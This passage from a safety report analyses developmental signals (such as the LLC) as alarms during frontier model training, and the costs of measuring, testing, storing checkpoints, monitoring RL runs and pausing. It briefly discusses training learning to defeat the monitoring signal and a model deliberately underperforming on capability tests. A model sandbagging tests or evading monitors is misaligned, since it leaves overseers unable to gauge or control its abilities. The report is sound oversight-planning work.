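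Many real transitions are harmless, so an alarm can correctly detect that the model has reorganised even when the tests find nothing dangerous. The team then can't easily tell whether the change is benign or the tests missed something. They can reasonably widen the tests once, record the result and leave the threshold alone until the run ends. If most alarms turn out this way, the signal measures development in general and needs to be narrower, perhaps by using only text on hazardous subjects.

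Staff may also stop taking alarms seriously, because at the 5 per cent rate nearly three in four would be false. Signs of this include slower responses, staff closing alarms without running the required test, and requests to loosen the limits in the middle of a run. Unannounced drills would help, for example using a checkpoint that the organisers have fine-tuned to have a forbidden skill.

The most damaging failure occurs when training starts to optimise the signal. Developers can cause this directly, by adding the signal to the training objective, or indirectly, by repeatedly choosing the recipes and checkpoints that trigger the fewest alarms. The signal then stops triggering alarms even as other measurements of the same behaviour get worse. The team should therefore reserve at least one measurement for auditing the others, and never use it to train models or choose between them.

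### Is testing at fixed intervals enough?

There is a good case for doing without developmental signals. A test of cyber skills measures something close to the harm itself, while linking the LLC to any harm takes a long chain of assumptions. Outsiders can easily check whether a company ran its tests on schedule. Most of the known abrupt changes also happen either too early to be dangerous or at points where the developer can plan a test. Time spent tuning signals could instead be spent improving the tests.

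The reply is that tests are expensive, so a team can run only a few full ones, and a signal might help it choose when. Suppose the budget allows nine full tests in 450,000 steps of pre-training. On a fixed schedule, with one test every 50,000 steps, a new ability would go unnoticed for 25,000 steps on average. Now suppose the team tests after every alarm and spreads the remaining tests evenly. The signal responds within 5,000 steps to the changes it detects, and a full test always finds an ability that is present. With two changes in the run, as before, the average delays would be:

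| Method | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Nine tests at fixed intervals | 25,000 steps |
| Signal with 80% detection and 1% false alarms | About 11,000 steps |
| Signal with 80% detection and 5% false alarms | 19,000 steps |
| Signal with 50% detection and 5% false alarms | About 34,000 steps |

A good signal would more than halve the delay, but a mediocre one would be worse than no signal, because its false alarms would use up tests that could have caught the changes it missed. Nobody yet knows which row describes the LLC or any other developmental signal in a large model, and the only way to find out is through replays on past runs.

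Signals could also help when a model deliberately does badly on tests, a problem that more frequent testing can't solve. A measurement of the weights, or of the activations on ordinary text, depends less directly on whether the model chooses to show an ability. If such a measurement changed sharply while the test scores stayed flat, the team would have a reason to try stronger elicitation.

For now, fixed-interval tests should remain the basis of the schedule, with extra tests at the end of each training stage and before the model gets new tools. An alarm can be a reason to add a test or bring one forward, but the absence of an alarm should never be a reason to cancel or postpone one.

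## What monitoring, testing and pausing cost

Reading a developmental signal can take very little computation. At published settings, measuring the whole K2-Horizon flagship at 90 checkpoints would use about 0.03 per cent of its pre-training computation. Stopping a cluster of 100,000 processors could cost $4.8 million a day. Most tests cost more than the measurement but less than the pause. Staff time and delay often cost more than the hardware.

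### The price of a GPU-hour

Developers train large models on GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel, and cloud companies rent these out by the hour. The estimates below assume $2 per GPU-hour, at the low end of current prices. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* reports that a buyer in Beijing bid 88,000 yuan a month in October for a server of Nvidia H100s. With eight GPUs to a server and seven yuan to the dollar, that is about $2.20 per GPU-hour.

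Other prices are higher. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, citing the data firm Silicon Data, reported in August that H100 rents had risen from just under $2 at the start of the year to nearly $3. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices on 1 October to $4.50 for an H100 and $5.40 for an H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The K2 Team used H200s. A developer renting thousands of GPUs on a long contract would probably pay less than the on-demand price.

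A cost estimate made in January would already be badly out of date. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts the rise in H200 rental prices since then at 160 per cent, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) puts it at 143 per cent. Both use figures from Ornn Data.

### Measuring a signal

Wang and colleagues estimated susceptibilities with 4 chains of 100 draws each and 16 sequences per batch, a total of 6,400 sequences. If each sequence were 8,192 tokens long, the length the K2 Team used in pre-training, one measurement would use about 52 million tokens, equivalent to 1.6 of the flagship's training steps. Repeating it at 90 milestone checkpoints would use 4.7 billion tokens, or 0.03 per cent of pre-training.

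If training takes six operations per active weight for each token, and each GPU completes 300 trillion useful operations a second, pre-training the flagship would take about 2 million GPU-hours and cost $4 million. The 90 measurements would cost about $1,250.

That figure is a minimum because it counts only the sequences used to update the weights. Calculating susceptibilities also requires the team to record the loss on every token it wants to study, at every draw. If those tokens come from 1,000 sequences, 400 draws add 3.3 billion tokens per checkpoint. Computing a loss without updating the weights takes about a third as much compute as training, but the full measurement still takes about 20 times as much compute as the minimum.

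Measuring parts of the model separately can take far more compute. The flagship has 61 layers with 48 attention heads each, or 2,928 heads in total. In the table, we assume that each part needs its own four chains at the published settings.

| What the team measures at 90 milestones | Share of pre-training computation | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 0.03% | $1,250 |
| The whole model, with losses recorded on 1,000 sequences | 0.7% | $27,000 |
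| The whole model, with 50 sampling steps between draws | 1.6% | $62,000 |
| Each layer separately | 1.9% | $76,000 |
| Each attention head separately | 92% | $3.7 million |

The third row covers the case where the sampler moves slowly and neighbouring draws are too similar to count as separate evidence. As the last row shows, measuring every head would take almost as much compute as training the model again, so a team could not copy the small-model method directly. It could instead measure a sample of heads, use shorter sequences or measure fewer checkpoints.

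Ji and colleagues used less compute by keeping sequences short. They made 49,588 estimates for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, covering its heads, other components, whole layers and the full model at 154 checkpoints. Each sequence had 128 tokens, so one checkpoint took about 54 million tokens for each of two versions of the bracket task. Sequences of 8,192 tokens would have raised that to 3.4 billion.

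The settings also need tuning. Ji and colleagues calibrated theirs on attention heads at one checkpoint, then adjusted them by hand for larger parts of the model. For the full model, they used one fifth of the step size they used for a single head and about eight times the localisation strength. If a team tried five step sizes and four localisation strengths at three checkpoints, it would make 60 trial measurements, two thirds as many as the 90 it wanted.

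The sampler has to hold the checkpoint's original weights, a perturbed copy and the gradients in memory. At 32 bits per number, these would take about 4.5 terabytes for the flagship. Each of the K2 Team's servers has eight H200s with 141 gigabytes of memory each, so the team would need at least five servers before allowing for the network's intermediate results. The team can run the four chains one after another on the same servers, but running them at once would require more memory.

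Engineering would probably cost more than the computation. Two engineers working for six months, at an assumed $500,000 a year each, would cost $500,000, or 400 times as much as the 90 whole-model measurements.

The larger uncertainty is whether the low-compute settings work at the flagship's size. Wang and colleagues used them on a model with 3 million parameters. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates susceptibilities for a reward model with 9 billion parameters, about a fortieth of the flagship's size. *Towards Spectroscopy* found 510 clusters of tokens in the 14-million-parameter Pythia, but only 241 to 358 in larger models. One suggested reason is that sampling gets harder as the number of weights grows. Even with a 3-million-parameter model, *Patterning* collected only enough susceptibilities for about 4,000 of 50,000 training steps, to save time and computation.

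### Keeping the checkpoints

A team can't measure a checkpoint that its software has deleted. The flagship's weights take up 758 gigabytes, and a full checkpoint takes up about 4.55 terabytes. The costs below assume a rough cloud storage price of $20 per terabyte per month.

| What the team keeps | Size | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from 90 milestones | 68 TB | $1,400 |
| Full checkpoints from 90 milestones | 410 TB | $8,200 |
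| Weights from all 1,800 checkpoints | 1,360 TB | $27,000 |
| Full checkpoints from all 1,800 | 8,200 TB | $164,000 |

Keeping the weights of every checkpoint for a year would cost about $330,000, or 8 per cent of the estimated cost of pre-training. That is reasonable if the team intends to try out a trigger on the saved checkpoints or trace when a behaviour began. Both uses require only the weights. The team needs to keep the optimizer's averages only for checkpoints from which it may want to resume training.

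Fast storage inside the training cluster costs more than this and has limited space, so the K2 Team deleted older checkpoints. According to *K2-Horizon*, a scheduled job also copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. Moving the data can cost money too, and each extra copy of a dangerous model must be protected from theft.

### Running the tests

The cost of a test depends mainly on how many people it needs. An automated test costs little to run once someone has built it, while a trial with human participants costs about the same each time. The table uses assumed prices, which a team should replace with its own quotes.

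| Test | Assumptions | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated agent test | 712 attempts at $2 each | $1,400 | Hours to days |
| Expert red-teaming | 10 experts for 10 working days at $1,500 a day | $150,000 | Two weeks |
| Uplift study, 100 participants | 5 days each, at $1,000 a day for pay, laboratory and supervision | $500,000 | Weeks, plus recruitment |
| Uplift study, 400 participants | The same | $2 million | Longer, unless more laboratories take part |

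The first row describes a test the size of the K2 Team's Terminal-Bench evaluation. Running ten tests of that size at all 90 milestones would cost about $1.3 million, nearly a third of the estimated pre-training cost. Running them only at every tenth milestone would cost about $130,000.

An uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who don't, as in the threat simulation described earlier. Fifty people in each group were too few to reliably detect a rise in success from 10 to 20 per cent. The number needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise is:

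n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

The study therefore needs about 400 people in total, which is why the cost in the last row is four times the cost in the row above. A developer could not afford to repeat the study at every checkpoint. The Frontier Model Forum suggests applying the results of occasional studies to representative models.

Preparing a checkpoint for testing also costs money. NVIDIA estimated that finishing copies of its Nemotron 3 Super model would have taken 16 per cent of the pre-training budget. For the K2-Horizon flagship, the same share would cost $640,000. Averaging checkpoints costs almost nothing by comparison, so it makes sense to try that first and finish copies only of checkpoints where the result matters.

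Tests also take time, and spending more money can't easily shorten it. The Forum describes an assessment that may go through automated tests, manual tests, technical analysis and expert review, then go back to elicitation if the model may have underperformed. More GPUs would speed up only part of this process. Contracting experts and preparing the test software before an alarm would save more time.

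Developers can also skip some tests. The Forum says that some developers set a minimum amount of training computation and normally don't run the full assessment on models below it. They make exceptions for specialised models, such as those trained mostly on biological sequences.

### Monitoring an RL run

OpenAI estimates that its live monitoring costs roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running the model to produce output. In an RL run, it covers the model's attempts at tasks but not the updates to its weights, so the cost relative to the whole run is lower:

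added cost = 0.2 × share of the run's computation spent on attempts

If attempts take 70 per cent of the computation, monitoring adds 14 per cent to the total. On 100,000 GPUs at $2 an hour, that is about $670,000 a day, so a week of monitoring costs about as much as leaving the same cluster idle for one day. If the developer can't get more GPUs, a 30-day run would take about four days longer instead.

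The 20 per cent is an average, and OpenAI says the figure varies substantially between workloads. It covers only computation, so the staff who answer alerts are an additional cost. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI has not said what share of its total computation it monitors, which makes it impossible to calculate the total cost. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

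A developmental signal can require far fewer resources than this, but if it is read only at milestones, it can't show what an agent did between them.

### Stopping the run

Suppose a developer leaves 100,000 GPUs idle for two weeks.

| Price per GPU-hour | Cost per day | Cost over two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| $2, the assumed price | $4.8 million | $67 million |
| $3, close to Silicon Data's H100 price | $7.2 million | $101 million |
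| $5.40, Nebius's on-demand H200 price | $13 million | $181 million |

During a pause, a developer that owns its GPUs loses the use of hardware it has already paid for. The rental price is a rough measure of what that use is worth. The developer also saves a little on electricity. The K2 Team's H200s draw up to 700 watts each. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 100,000 such GPUs would use up to about $134,000 of electricity a day, less than 3 per cent of the $4.8 million.

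These figures are upper limits on the hardware cost, at each price, because a developer will usually find other work for the GPUs. If it reassigns a share r of them to work worth a fraction v of the paused training, the loss is:

hardware cost = GPUs × hours × price × (1 − rv)

If 80 per cent of the GPUs move to work worth 70 per cent as much, the two-week loss falls from $67 million to about $30 million. OpenAI shifted some GPUs to smaller training jobs and evaluations in August, although some workloads had to wait until their environments were more secure.

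The other costs of a pause have no such limit. If a new model would bring in an extra $5 billion a year, releasing it two weeks late would postpone about $190 million of revenue, nearly three times the cost of the idle hardware at $2 an hour. The postponed profit is smaller, because serving the model also costs money. The developer never recovers that profit if competitors' models would make the new one obsolete on the same date regardless of the delay.

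Staff costs are easier to estimate. At an assumed $1 million per person per year, 100 of the employees Anthropic moved to safety projects would cost about $12 million over the first six weeks of its delay. Anthropic would have paid them anyway, so the loss is the work they would otherwise have done, and their safety work may be worth more.

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but its August post gives no figure. The statement also covers engineering work on OpenAI's research environments, much of which the company would have needed even without a two-week pause. The pause may therefore have caused less lasting expense and delay than the statement suggests.

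The length of a pause is often unknown at the start. The Next Web quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, as saying that developers should get enough time to meet a safety standard rather than be given a fixed delay. A developer that accepts this should budget for a pause by the day and decide in advance who can approve more time.

### Testing a copy while training continues

Testing a copy of the model while training continues usually costs far less than pausing the run. Suppose the tests need 1,000 GPUs for two weeks, which costs about $670,000. If the main run stops during that time and its 100,000 GPUs stand idle, the total is $68 million.

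If the run continues, the developer risks having to throw the new training away. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the tests find a danger serious enough for the developer to go back to the tested checkpoint. The expected loss is then 10 per cent of $67 million, which brings the total to about $7.4 million. On hardware cost alone, continuing is cheaper unless the developer is almost certain to discard the new training.

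In return, the developer accepts two more weeks with a model that may be dangerous and is still improving. Someone could steal the model before the results arrive, and in an RL run it could cause harm itself. Stopping would cost about $60 million more, which would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an incident causing $10 billion of damage by more than 0.6 percentage points. The developer can't measure that chance precisely, and other people would bear much of the damage, so it has a financial reason to underestimate the chance.

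The same figures show why a weak signal shouldn't stop a run. At the 5 per cent false-alarm rate used earlier, a team would expect about 4.4 false alarms across the 88 milestones where nothing relevant had changed. Expert red-teaming after every false alarm would cost about $660,000 in total, while pausing for two weeks each time would cost about $300 million in idle hardware and add about nine weeks to the run.

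When a run has to wait for a result, finishing the test one day sooner saves up to $4.8 million, more than twice the cost of the larger uplift study, so it is worth paying to have tests ready in advance. Testing during planned breaks costs even less. K2-Horizon's training had gaps between stages for preparing data, running small experiments and waiting for the cluster, and a developer can test a checkpoint during such a gap without extending it.
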